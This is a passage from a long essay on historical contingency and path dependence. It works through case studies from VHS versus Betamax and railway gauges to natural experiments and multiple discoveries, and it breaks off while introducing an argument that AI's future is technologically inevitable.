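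Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for two years before RCA started selling VHS recorders there in the summer of 1977. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. Liebowitz and Margolis cite a summary of four reviews in *Consumer Reports*. Reviewers preferred the VHS picture in two of them and the Betamax picture in one, and found no difference in the fourth, although many people remember Betamax as having the better picture.

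VHS overcame Betamax's head start, as the better platform did in Hossain and Morgan's laboratory experiments. It also won in Europe and Japan. Those markets are the closest this case comes to a rerun of history, but they weren't very independent, because the same manufacturers were competing everywhere.

Self-reinforcing growth still played a part in the success of VHS. According to Puffert, Michael Cusumano and colleagues found that film rental shops favoured the more common format only after VHS was well ahead. Before that, manufacturers and distributors had backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so. Cusumano and colleagues attribute the initial lead to VHS's playing time, JVC's willingness to share the format and the large factories of JVC's allies.

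These were all company decisions that could have gone differently. If Sony had chosen a bigger cassette in 1975, Betamax might well have won. A one-hour format seems much less likely to have won, because buyers cared so much about playing time. It therefore seems close to inevitable that the winning format would be long enough for a film, whichever brand won.

Liebowitz and Margolis make a more general argument about ownership, using Arthur's case in which everyone chooses technology A because it is better at first, although B would have been better in the long run. In the version they use, 100 adopters get a total benefit of 1,450 from A and would have got 1,750 from B. A company that owned B could therefore outbid the owner of A by selling B at a loss to the first customers and recovering the money from later ones.

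This works only if B has an owner and the owner can foresee how good B will become. JVC met both conditions reasonably well. But nobody owned the width of a railway track, and nobody in the 1950s knew which nuclear reactor design would turn out to be best.

### Light-water reactors

Most nuclear power stations use ordinary water, called light water in the industry, to cool the reactor and to slow the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Other designs use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or use graphite to slow the neutrons and gas to cool the reactor.

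Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the success of light-water reactors largely to the US Navy, which developed them to drive submarines. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* recounts how Admiral Hyman Rickover's team then adapted a naval reactor for the first civilian power station, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and had it running in less than four years. The government was in a hurry to demonstrate a peaceful use of nuclear technology during the Cold War.

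None of this was random, but it was an accident in the sense David (1999) uses in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, where people settle a matter for reasons that have little to do with the consequences that later interest us. The Navy wanted to power submarines and was not responsible for the cost of household electricity.

Light water's head start grew as engineers learned from each plant how to build the next one. A utility that chose another design would have had to pay for lessons that light-water builders had already learned. This was the main cost of switching, and it rose with every order. By the end of 1975 light water dominated the world market, according to a history by Bupp and Derian quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. Only Canada's heavy-water design, CANDU, remained as a possible competitor.

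CANDU's survival is decent evidence that at least one alternative to light water was workable. Gas-graphite reactors are harder to judge. Britain and France promoted them for 15 years, but France sold the last one, to Spain, in 1967, and ten years later no manufacturer offered them. They may have been worse, or light water may already have been too far ahead. Cowan writes that light water is considered inferior to other technologies, and Puffert reports that Cowan sees sound scientific reasons to think other designs might have overtaken it with equal development.

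Liebowitz and Margolis make a fair objection about electric cars that also applies to reactors. Nobody can know what engineers would have learned from machines they never built, so nobody can refute the claim that the abandoned technology would have turned out better. There is much better evidence that the Navy gave light-water reactors their lead than that the world lost a superior reactor as a result.

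### Railway gauges

More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. This gauge comes from a horse-drawn coal tramway that served a few mines near Newcastle, England, where the engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience. Stephenson kept the gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many early lines in Britain, continental Europe and North America.

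Railways came unusually close to adopting a different standard gauge. Stephenson's rivals for the Liverpool and Manchester contract proposed a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert, who has studied the history of gauges in detail, concludes that the world's railway gauges would have been different, perhaps very different, if the rivals had won or if Stephenson had trained at almost any other mine.

The wider gauge would almost certainly have worked, since India has built a vast network with it. Engineers have usually preferred gauges wider than Stephenson's, and many would choose one today if they could start again.

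Trains can run from one line to another only if the gauges match, so new railways nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connected to. Track and wheels also wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit the parts still in use, so the gauge has outlasted every rail and wheel of the 1830s.

Choosing Stephenson's gauge over a wider one seems to have cost fairly little, since engineers do not think the gain from widening it now would justify the expense. Having several gauges at once has cost more. North America had six in wide use by the 1870s, mostly because early builders were thinking of local traffic and used whichever gauge their engineer preferred. Once long-distance traffic grew, the railway companies cooperated and soon agreed on a standard. Spain's separate gauge has become more of a nuisance as its trade with the rest of Europe has grown, but Spain has kept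 it because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion.

Puffert finds that no significant part of the world has replaced its early track gauges with a new one. Countries that unified their tracks chose one of the gauges they had started with. Of all these cases, this is the most convincing example of an accident with a lasting effect. The effect is modest, because railways would still have run in much the same places if the rails had been nine and a half inches further apart.

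### Petrol and electric cars

The choice of engine for cars had much larger consequences. In 1900, petrol, electric and steam cars were equal contenders in the United States, but a decade later petrol dominated. In *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, Taalbi and Nielsen (2021) examined why, using data on more than 36,000 American car models from 1895 to 1942.

In an article for Scientific American, Taalbi and Nielsen argue that electric cars lost mainly because too few places had electricity, rather than because they were worse cars, which is the usual explanation. Electric cars did cost more, but not relative to their performance. In the 1910s they averaged about 90 miles on a charge, partly because they were small and light. *Infrastructure killed the electric car* (Bakker, 2021) summarises Taalbi and Nielsen's estimate that electric cars might have taken between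 68 and 79 per cent of the market if the grid had developed twenty years earlier.

Taalbi and Nielsen's result is better evidence than most case histories offer, because it rests on thousands of car models and an explicit calculation of what might have happened. It supports the view that the electric car was viable, but it is much weaker evidence that the electric car lost by accident. The calculation assumes that the grid arrived twenty years early, which is a very large change, and electricity spread slowly for ordinary reasons, such as the expense of running wires to scattered farms. The result is therefore compatible with Page's view that petrol would have won nearly every rerun of history.

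Small events may still have had a small effect, as Arthur suggested for steam, but nobody has identified one that would have made electric cars dominant. The estimate also implies that even with the early grid, between a fifth and a third of cars would not have been electric.

Whatever gave petrol cars their lead, filling stations spread along with them, and drivers who later wanted to switch to electric cars lacked chargers, as in Brenner and zu Jeddeloh's example of path-furrowing. *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision* (2022), a study of 422 Norwegian municipalities between 2010 and 2017, found the same problem when electric cars returned. According to the MIT Center for Energy and Environmental Policy Research, the first charging stations had a lasting and growing effect on electric car sales, but each new charger had less effect as the network expanded.

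The dominance of petrol was metastable. For most of the twentieth century it looked as secure as any standard in this section, but better batteries and government support have weakened it. Its effects will last longer, because much of the carbon dioxide that petrol cars released will stay in the air for centuries. Bakker reports that emissions per car could have been 60 per cent lower with the earlier grid.

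### How far to trust a famous case

Economists picked these technologies because their stories were striking and seemed to illustrate a theory, so the list is almost no evidence of how often accidents decide such contests. If chance had settled only ten of a thousand technical standards, those ten would still be more than enough examples for a textbook.

The selection of famous cases could also make accidental wins look rarer than they were. A contest is likely to become famous only if people remember the loser. If two designs were equally good but the firm behind one went bankrupt in its first year, there may be no enthusiasts to complain and no records to show what its design could have done.

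David and the critics also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Liebowitz and Margolis want a documented loss before they will accept that a market failed. David answers that, where the benefits of a technology grow with its use, theory gives no reason to expect the best one to win, so those who believe it did should have to show it. Both positions are defensible as rules for deciding when a government should intervene, but neither helps much in estimating the probability that a different technology would have won.

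David asks a historian who claims a branch point to show that there were several workable paths, that each would have tended to persist once taken, and that whatever settled the choice had little to do with its later consequences. Railway gauges meet this test well, because a rival team proposed a different gauge in a real bid. QWERTY meets it less clearly, since it is uncertain whether the Ideal keyboard could have attracted enough typing schools. For electric cars, it is unclear whether anything small settled the choice at all.

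Even a case that passes depends on judgement about what people would have done in circumstances they never faced. Puffert is probably right that a different contract in the 1820s would have changed the world's railways, but a later engineer with Stephenson's influence might have preferred the narrower gauge and brought it back. A historian can argue that this was unlikely, but cannot reliably estimate its probability from a single railway's history.

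## Natural experiments: what followed when chance struck

A natural experiment provides the comparison that a single railway lacks. If luck alone decided which people or places an accident hit, the ones it missed show roughly what would have happened to the others without it. On 9 August 1945, for example, cloud hid the Japanese city of Kokura from an American bomber crew, who dropped their atomic bomb on Nagasaki instead.

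Accidents rarely strike purely at random, so researchers usually compare changes instead of levels. Suppose a group that suffered some accident grows by 30 per cent afterwards, while a similar group that escaped it grows by 20 per cent. The first group would probably have grown by about 20 per cent anyway, so the accident accounts for only the other 10 percentage points. Researchers who use this method, called difference-in-differences, assume that the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. They can't check this directly, but they can check whether the groups were growing at the same rate beforehand.

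### When a star scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. They used software to group each paper that one of these researchers had led in the last five years of life with other papers on closely related topics. Each group formed a narrow subfield, with about 76 papers on average by the time the researcher died.

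This gave them 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. They compared these with 31,142 subfields whose stars were still alive, matching them on the journal and year of the original paper, its citations, the number of its authors and the star's age.

After a star's death, papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Co-authors had written only about a ninth of the papers, so total output rose by about 5 per cent, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Subfields that lost a star had followed similar trends to the comparison subfields before the deaths, and the gap between them widened in the years that followed.

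The extra papers were disproportionately ones that other scientists went on to cite heavily:

| Eventual citations, compared with all papers from the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| Between the top 25% and the top 5% | +13% |
| Between the top 5% and the top 1% | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero.

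Most of the new authors came from other fields. They worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on more recent research and were less likely to build on the star's work. Few of the stars could have used grants or journals to keep them out. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award federal health research grants, and another three edited journals. But entry rose by about 13 per cent after the deaths of the more highly cited stars, against 4 per cent after the deaths of the less cited ones. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure.

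The timing of these deaths was close to random, but about half of the stars died after a long illness, which could have given them time to arrange a succession. The main results also held for the 41 per cent who died suddenly.

A scientist's death can therefore change who works on a problem and which ideas they bring to it. There is much less evidence that it changes what scientists eventually discover. Azoulay and colleagues found that the newcomers did not publish more overall, so their work in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Their papers did not generally overturn the subfield's accepted views. Every star eventually retires or dies, so an early death may only have let newcomers in sooner.

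### Where the wartime research money went

During the Second World War the US government set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which paid firms and universities to work on radar, penicillin, rockets and the early stages of the atomic bomb. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected all 2,254 of its contracts, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, and studied what happened afterwards in the places that had done the work.

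They divided the country into clusters, each covering one type of technology in one county. For each cluster they calculated the share of patents from 1941 to 1948 that the office had funded. Patenting in clusters with high and low shares followed the same trend before 1940 and diverged afterwards. A cluster with twice the wartime share had about 20 per cent more patenting by 1960, relative to pre-war levels, and 30 per cent more by 1970.

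Middlesex County in Massachusetts, home of MIT and Harvard, is an extreme case. It was not a centre of electronics before the war, but the office put its main radar laboratory there. The county's electronics patenting rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back, and by 1960 was ten times its pre-war level.

The contracts ended with the war, so something else must have kept the clusters growing. Gross and Sampat found that neither patents building directly on the wartime inventions nor later patents by the original contractors explained the growth. The effect was similar whether or not a cluster received much government money after the war. New firms started up in the funded clusters, and existing firms moved in from other places and other technologies. This pattern fits increasing returns, in which each arrival makes the place more attractive to the next.

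The office chose people who could deliver quickly and problems that mattered to the war, so the contracts were not random. Like the Navy's choice of light-water reactors, the result is an accident only in Paul David's sense. Equal growth before 1940 is reassuring, but Middlesex may still have been well placed for an electronics boom that had not yet begun.

Two further findings limit how much the funding can explain. The effect came entirely from the 5 per cent of counties that had patented most in the 1930s, so the contracts helped determine which of the already strong places grew stronger. Some of the gain may also have been invention that would otherwise have happened elsewhere, since invention declined after the war in clusters with little wartime funding.

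Patenting in the most heavily funded technologies grew over 50 per cent more in the United States than in Britain and France. The comparison accounts for general war damage to the British and French economies, but not for anything that held back their electronics in particular. It suggests that the war changed where the electronics industry grew, and probably how fast, but not that the industry would never have existed without the war.

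### Assassins who missed

In November 1939 Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near the speaker's platform. In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken collected 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, 59 of which killed the target. They compared the successful attempts with serious ones that failed, like this one, because whether a serious attempt succeeds is largely luck, whereas countries where someone tries to kill the leader differ from other countries in many ways.

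Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after one survived an attempt. The deaths of democratic leaders made no detectable difference to institutions. Part of the gap may be due to surviving autocrats cracking down on opponents. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 59 deaths, spread over many kinds of country.

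As with the star scientists, the accident mattered more where one person had been dominant. This is more useful than a general verdict on whether individuals matter in history, because it indicates where to look for branch points.

### Bombed cities and portage towns

American bombing in the Second World War destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities and made 40 per cent of their people homeless. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Davis and Weinstein asked whether the damage permanently changed which cities were large. They followed 303 cities, about 80 per cent of them virtually untouched by the bombs.

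They first used deaths and destroyed buildings to estimate how much of each city's population change between 1940 and 1947 was due to the bombing. They then measured how this wartime change related to growth after 1947. A coefficient of 0 would mean that cities recovered none of their losses, and −1 that they recovered all of them. By 1960 the coefficient was −1.05. After adjusting for prewar growth, it was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965. The typical city had regained its relative size within about 20 years, although the margin of error on the last figure is also consistent with a recovery of only about 70 per cent.

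Government aid explains little of the growth of Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki between 1947 and 1960. The cities grew by 55 to 96 per cent, and reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of that.

A more serious objection is that most people who left were refugees, who may simply have gone home. Davis and Weinstein respond by pointing to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where the bombs immediately killed about 21 and 8.5 per cent of residents, respectively. Those cities recovered too, although Hiroshima did not return to its earlier trend until the 1970s. The cloud over Kokura determined who lived and who died, but it seems to have made little lasting difference to the relative sizes of Kokura and Nagasaki.

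Davis and Weinstein think the main reason is geography, since coasts, rivers and plains stay where they are when a city burns. They also found that Japan's most crowded regions were much the same in 725 as in 1998. The rankings of 39 regions by population density in those two years have a correlation of 0.71.

American river towns are harder to explain in this way. Along the fall line in the south-eastern United States, rivers drop over their last rapids before the sea. Boats had to stop there, and people carried the goods overland, a practice called portage. Traders settled there, and early factories used the falling water for power. Richmond, Virginia, grew up at one of these sites.

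Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, examined sites in the South, the Mid-Atlantic and the Midwest where people once had to carry cargo around falls. Nobody has needed to do this for generations, yet the sites still matter to where people live. *Portage*, an earlier version of the study, describes their importance as continuing and even increasing. If current natural advantages alone determined where cities are, these towns should have shrunk towards the size of their neighbours once the original advantage disappeared.

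### Why the bombs faded and the portages did not

The two results are compatible given what already existed when each event happened. Japan had a settled pattern of cities when the bombs fell, so in the landscape model the bombing was a hard kick to a ball in a deep valley. The bombs destroyed buildings but left the harbours, the railway routes, land ownership and everyone's expectation that Osaka would remain a big city. Firms had good reason to rebuild where their customers and suppliers were also likely to return.

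The portage sites had no established settlement pattern to return to. A town of a few hundred people could become the obvious place for the next merchant to settle, and by the time railways arrived it had warehouses, banks and a labour force. The falls helped determine which settlement pattern the region developed, and that pattern lasted after the falls had stopped mattering.

In an extract from their later paper *History and the Sizes of Cities*, reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, Bleakley and Lin argue that such towns persist because history led to one of several stable patterns, not because their old buildings have yet to wear out. An accident can therefore have effects that last longer than the buildings, because a stable pattern can outlast every building in it, as Stephenson's gauge outlasted the rails of the 1830s.

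Allen and Donaldson (2017) express this idea mathematically in *The Geography of Path Dependence*. They derive conditions under which a country has only one path forward from any given starting point, but different starting points can lead to different long-run patterns of settlement.

Davis and Weinstein's reading may therefore go too far. Their evidence is strong against the theory that every shock to a city's size is permanent, but weaker as evidence that geography rather than self-reinforcing growth brought people back, because either would have done so. MIT lecture slides list studies that replicated the bombing result in Germany and Vietnam, but the cities in those countries were also already established.

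The wartime contracts resemble the portages more than the bombs because they came before the industry had settled in particular places. Gross and Sampat note that many of the electronics industries they studied had barely taken shape before the war. The same sum spent in 1970 might have had much less effect.

Bleakley and Lin's portage study is evidence of path dependence, because it shows that an effect can remain after its cause disappears, but it does not show that the cause was an accident. A branch point needs an event that could easily have gone otherwise, and given those rivers and those boats, towns at the falls were quite likely.

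### When neighbours count as evidence

Bleakley and Lin's study belongs to a large literature on persistence, which links present conditions in a place to events there long ago. In a summary for the policy site VoxEU, the economist Morgan Kelly lists some of its questions, including whether medieval pogroms foreshadowed support for the Nazis and whether the slave trade still affects trust between people in Africa. In *The standard errors of persistence* (2019), Kelly argues that many of the answers look far more certain than they are.

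Nearby places resemble one another, which makes effects harder to establish. Suppose a researcher has data on 100 towns, 20 in each of five regions. All the towns in a region share the same history, and the unexplained part of their prosperity has a correlation of 0.5 within regions. By a standard formula, the 100 towns then contain about as much information as 10 unrelated ones. Treating the towns as unrelated makes the calculated margin of error about a third of its true size. An effect that seems to be 3.3 standard errors from zero, which would arise by chance about once in a thousand times, is actually about one standard error away and could easily be due to chance.

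Kelly demonstrated the problem with artificial maps of random noise, in which nearby points tended to have similar values. One map often appeared to explain another, with significance levels wrong by several orders of magnitude. Kelly then examined 27 published studies and found that in many of them, noise explained the modern outcome at least as well as the historical cause did. *Understanding persistence* (2020), a set of slides on the same problem, counts 14 of 25 studies with results more than 3.3 standard errors from zero, and suggests that such results may be too good to be true.

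Supporters of this research can reply that many studies do more than compare distant places. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, who wrote the study of medieval pogroms, also compared towns with others close by, which removes much of the influence of broad regional trends. A result that fails Kelly's test may still be true, since weak evidence for an effect is not evidence against it. The dispute has continued, and *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) proposes a new regression method to deal with it.

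Kelly's criticism weakens some natural experiments more than others. Bombing depended partly on geography, because northern Japan was largely out of range. But Davis and Weinstein's first estimate is nearly 11 standard errors from zero, and it would still be more than three from zero if the true standard error were three times as large.

The study of star scientists has less room for error. Its estimate of an 8.6 per cent rise is only 2.8 standard errors from zero, and subfields can also be neighbours, since a discovery in one can affect work in another. Azoulay and colleagues treat all of a star's subfields as related when they calculate the margin of error, and they give a technical reason to think their method also handles stable links between different stars' subfields. If the true margin were still twice their estimate because of those links, the result would no longer be distinguishable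 from chance.

### Petrov, Arkhipov and the wars that did not happen

Some of the best-known stories about chance concern disasters that somebody averted. They resemble the failed assassinations, except that there are no comparable cases in which the disaster happened.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Ground radar later showed no missiles. Investigators concluded that the system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

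Petrov's judgement was good, and another officer might well have reported an attack. But Petrov had no authority to launch missiles. His warning would have gone to senior commanders and then to the Soviet leadership, who could have waited for radar to confirm it. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no single system could have triggered a nuclear response, because the leadership needed confirmation from several sources. Russia has an interest in making its safeguards sound reliable, and leaders expecting an attack might not have waited. Still, a nuclear launch would have required several people after Petrov to make mistakes.

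On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyer crews dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed war might have started and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down after talking to the political officer and to Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, and brought the submarine up.

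The officers' accounts don't clearly support the popular version, in which two officers voted to fire and Arkhipov alone refused. Arkhipov said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when low-flying American aircraft fired near it and Savitsky thought they were attacking. A captain from the same flotilla doubted that anyone had come close to firing. The surviving officers disagreed about whether their orders let them use the torpedo without permission from Moscow.

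If a nuclear weapon had exploded at sea, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev would still have had to decide what to do next. On the same day, a Soviet missile crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, and Kennedy chose not to retaliate. A nuclear attack that sank several ships would have been much harder to leave unanswered, but Kennedy's response shows that one deadly incident did not automatically lead to war.

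How much Petrov's decision mattered depends on what would have happened after a report of an attack, and nobody knows those probabilities. Suppose a typical officer in his place had a 50 per cent chance of reporting an attack, senior commanders a 20 per cent chance of accepting the report before radar could confirm it, and the leadership a 10 per cent chance of then launching. The risk of war would have been 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If each probability had been 80 per cent, the risk would have been 51 per cent, and the record of that night is compatible with both figures.

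An averted event can show that a particular failure is possible, and sometimes which safeguard stopped it, but not how much difference the failure would have made. The 1983 false alarm showed that the satellites could mistake sunlight for missiles. Petrov could easily have reported an attack, and the outcome would then have depended on later safeguards. Anyone who cites him as evidence about whether history is inevitable has to make an assumption about how those safeguards would have worked.

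A 1 per cent chance of nuclear war is still an enormous risk to have run by accident, so the case for better warning systems holds even if war was unlikely that night.

### How long anyone has watched

Most of these studies cover a few decades. Azoulay and colleagues traced subfields for about ten years after a death, and Gross and Sampat followed patents for 25 years after the war. The record from the portage towns is much longer but still covers only a few centuries.

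Studies that cover longer periods also tend to have weaker comparisons. Over time, people, firms and ideas move between the places an accident hit and the places it missed, so the places it missed no longer show what would have happened without it. Later wars and new technologies may also affect the two groups differently.

Even a perfect comparison could not show that a town's advantage is permanent, because the advantage could fade too slowly for a 150-year study to detect and still disappear within a few thousand years. For the same reason, the 130 years that Japan has had two mains frequencies cannot show that the split is permanent.

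## Independent inventors and separate civilisations: the evidence for inevitability

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer notified the patent office of an almost identical design. If illness had kept Bell's lawyer at home that day, Gray might have got the patent, but the world would still have had telephones. If most inventions are like this one, accidents matter much less than the stories of QWERTY and Stephenson's railway gauge suggest.

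### Discoveries that several people made

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that, as far as they could tell, two or more people had made independently. The list includes calculus, logarithms, oxygen, photography and natural selection, and it credits four people with discovering sunspots in 1611. The usual explanation is that every discovery builds on existing knowledge and tools, so once these exist, many people can take the next step. Once there were boats and steam engines, for example, somebody was very likely to combine them.

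In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) wrote that the history of science records thousands of "multiples", discoveries made independently by more than one person. He had earlier suggested, in a passage reproduced in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that seem to have happened only once. Researchers usually abandon a problem when someone else publishes the answer, so many discoveries credited to one person may be ones that others would also have made. The historian John Hedley Brooke notes that Merton's evidence included scientists' concern for priority. Scientists who worry about being first presumably expect someone else to make the same discovery soon.

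The work of the chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish comes close to a test of this idea. Many of his discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again.

Merton used multiple independent discoveries to explain what geniuses contribute. He argued that a genius does the work of many less talented scientists, who together would eventually have made the same discoveries. If so, the early death of a genius would delay those discoveries but not prevent them.

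Merton was careful about the word "inevitable", though. Historians rarely know everyone who tried and failed to solve a problem, so nobody can tell how many competent people must work on it before a solution becomes likely. Merton warned that if funders tried to avoid duplication by paying only one team, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

### How many discoveries people miss

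A long list of multiples, discoveries that two or more people made independently, doesn't show that people find nearly everything within reach. If 1,000 successful searches are each equally likely to end in any of 1,000 possible discoveries, people make each discovery once on average, but by chance they make some several times and miss others. By the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting independent events, the chance that nobody makes a particular discovery is e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent. The chance that exactly one person makes it is also about 37 per cent, which leaves about 26 per cent for multiples.

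| Average number of people who make each discovery | Nobody makes it | One person makes it | Two or more make it | Multiples as a share of known discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every discovery | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 for half of them, 0 for the rest | 57% | 14% | 30% | 69% |
| 0.05 for every discovery | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |

Historians see only the discoveries that somebody made. In the top row, 42 per cent of those are multiples, even though people missed more than a third of what they could have found. In the middle row, researchers crowd into half of the possible subjects and ignore the rest, which makes multiples more common but also causes people to miss more discoveries. A higher share of multiples can therefore result from a less thorough search.

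Independent discoveries of the same thing can be rare even if most discoveries do not depend on one person, because once the first is published, others learn of it before they can make it themselves. *Busses come in threes, why do proofs come in twos*, a 2011 blog post about mathematicians who prove the same theorem at nearly the same time, models the chance that a second proof follows the first before the news spreads. If other mathematicians would produce λ proofs on average in a period T, and the news takes a time u to reach them, the chance of a second independent proof is 1 − e^(−λu/T).

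For example, if others would prove the theorem once every ten years on average, and the news of the first proof takes six months to spread, the chance of a second proof in that time is only about 5 per cent. But if the first mathematician had never worked on the problem, there would still have been an 86 per cent chance that somebody else would prove the theorem within 20 years.

### How common multiples are

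In *How common is independent discovery?*, Matt Clancy points out that lists like Ogburn and Thomas's show only that independent discovery is possible, because their compilers collected examples and did not survey all discoveries. He therefore looked for studies that came closer to a survey.

In 1966, Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics whether anyone had beaten them to a result. Some 63 per cent had been beaten at least once, and 1.2 per cent had already been beaten on their current project. If they were halfway through those projects on average, about 2.5 per cent of projects would be beaten before they finished. Hill and Stein found a similar rate, 2.9 per cent, among biologists who work out the structures of proteins. These biologists usually submit their results to a confidential database before publication, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had been working on the same structure.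 The rate for American patents was far lower, with 1,329 rulings on competing claims to the same invention against about 6.3 million patents, or 0.02 per cent.

Clancy calculates that if the chance of someone else publishing an idea is a constant 2 to 3 per cent each year, the chance that nobody else will publish it within 20 years is 54 to 67 per cent. Most individual papers may therefore be far from inevitable.

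Important ideas are probably much less likely to be lost. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group, and papers on proteins solved by more than one team received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. If an idea has a 10 per cent chance of being rediscovered each year, the chance that it remains unpublished for 20 years falls to 12 per cent.

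Clancy concludes that the broad structure of human knowledge is robust to chance, but its details are not. Discoveries whose importance becomes clear only later depend most on chance, because few people are looking for them. Fleming's discovery of penicillin may have been one of these.

Wars have also separated scientists who would otherwise have read each other's work. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and citations to enemy scientists' papers fell by 85 per cent relative to their earlier share. The titles of papers on the two sides became less alike every year until the war ended. These measurements did not show that the two sides kept making the same discoveries in parallel.

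Soviet and American mathematicians also specialised in different subjects during the Cold War. In 1990 the American mathematician Persi Diaconis described asking a Soviet colleague about a problem that had been a puzzle for 20 years, and learning that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. It is less clear that either country missed the most important ideas. Clancy notes that ending the separation had no obvious large effect on the quality of mathematics, perhaps because the main results had already crossed the border or because both sides had found them independently.

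### When two discoveries count as one

Anyone who counts multiples has to decide whether two people found the same thing. Ogburn and Thomas included the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, which Kant proposed in 1755 and Laplace developed in more scientific detail in 1796. *Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports the criticism that some famous cases fit the description of multiple discovery much better than others. A looser description makes a match more likely, as "an electric light" does compared with Edison's lamp.

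Ogburn and Thomas also included Gregor Mendel's 1865 work on heredity, which three botanists rediscovered in 1900. The rediscovery is good evidence that somebody would have found Mendel's laws eventually. But biologists went without the laws for 35 years even though Mendel had published them, so the case is also evidence of how long an available idea can go unused.

It can be equally hard to tell whether two people worked independently. Ogburn and Thomas noted that in several of their cases, one claimant or that claimant's followers had questioned whether the other worked independently. For example, Newton's supporters accused Leibniz of taking calculus from Newton, though Ogburn and Thomas accepted the usual verdict that both deserve credit.

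Even a rumour can weaken the evidence that a repeated discovery provides for inevitability. Suppose two teams prove the same theorem within months of each other, but the second had heard which approach was working for the first. The second proof would then be little evidence that anyone else would have thought of that approach, even if the second team never saw any of the first team's work.

### Societies that developed apart

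Independence is much less doubtful when an ocean separates the inventors. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, people there had developed separately from Europeans for more than 10,000 years. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) notes that the Aztecs and the Spanish nevertheless both had irrigated farms, cities with street grids, dyed cotton cloth, money, monumental stone buildings, a monarch, a hereditary nobility and officials who collected taxes.

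People took up farming independently in at least half a dozen regions, built cities and states in several, and invented writing three or four times. So it is very unlikely that any of these developments depended on a single lucky accident in the Middle East.

There are few independent cases, though. The Spanish had not invented most of the things on the list. They had learned to use zero, for example, from Arabic-speaking scholars, who had learned it from India. Europe, Asia and North Africa had exchanged ideas for thousands of years, so for many technologies they are closer to one case than to dozens. The comparison also starts with a society that already had cities. People in Australia, who lived largely apart from the rest of the world for tens of thousands of years, had no cities, writing or smelted metal before Europeans arrived.

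Even the societies that did build cities differed in important ways. Nobody in the Americas smelted iron before Europeans came, and no American state had ocean-going fleets like those of Spain. The Incas ran an empire of millions of people without writing as scholars usually define it, keeping records on knotted cords. Writing also appeared in Mesopotamia more than 2,000 years before it appeared in Mexico.

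Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply for the Cosmos Institute, Luke Drago objects that people in Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. The Maya even built raised, paved roads, one more than 60 miles long.

Historians often explain the absence of carts by the lack of animals to pull them. Drago answers that people could have pushed handcarts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on the animals' backs. The lack of large draught animals probably still mattered, because it removed the most valuable use of a cart. Steep ground would also have made handcarts less attractive in many places. But the wheeled toys show that people can have an idea for centuries without using it in what seems the obvious way.

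### The argument that the future is already written

Barnett and colleagues founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They argue that whatever anyone chooses now, people will end up with much the same technologies, and will reach them in a similar order and by similar means. Their case has four premises:

- **Technologies have prerequisites.** Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses, or light a house with electricity before learning to generate it.
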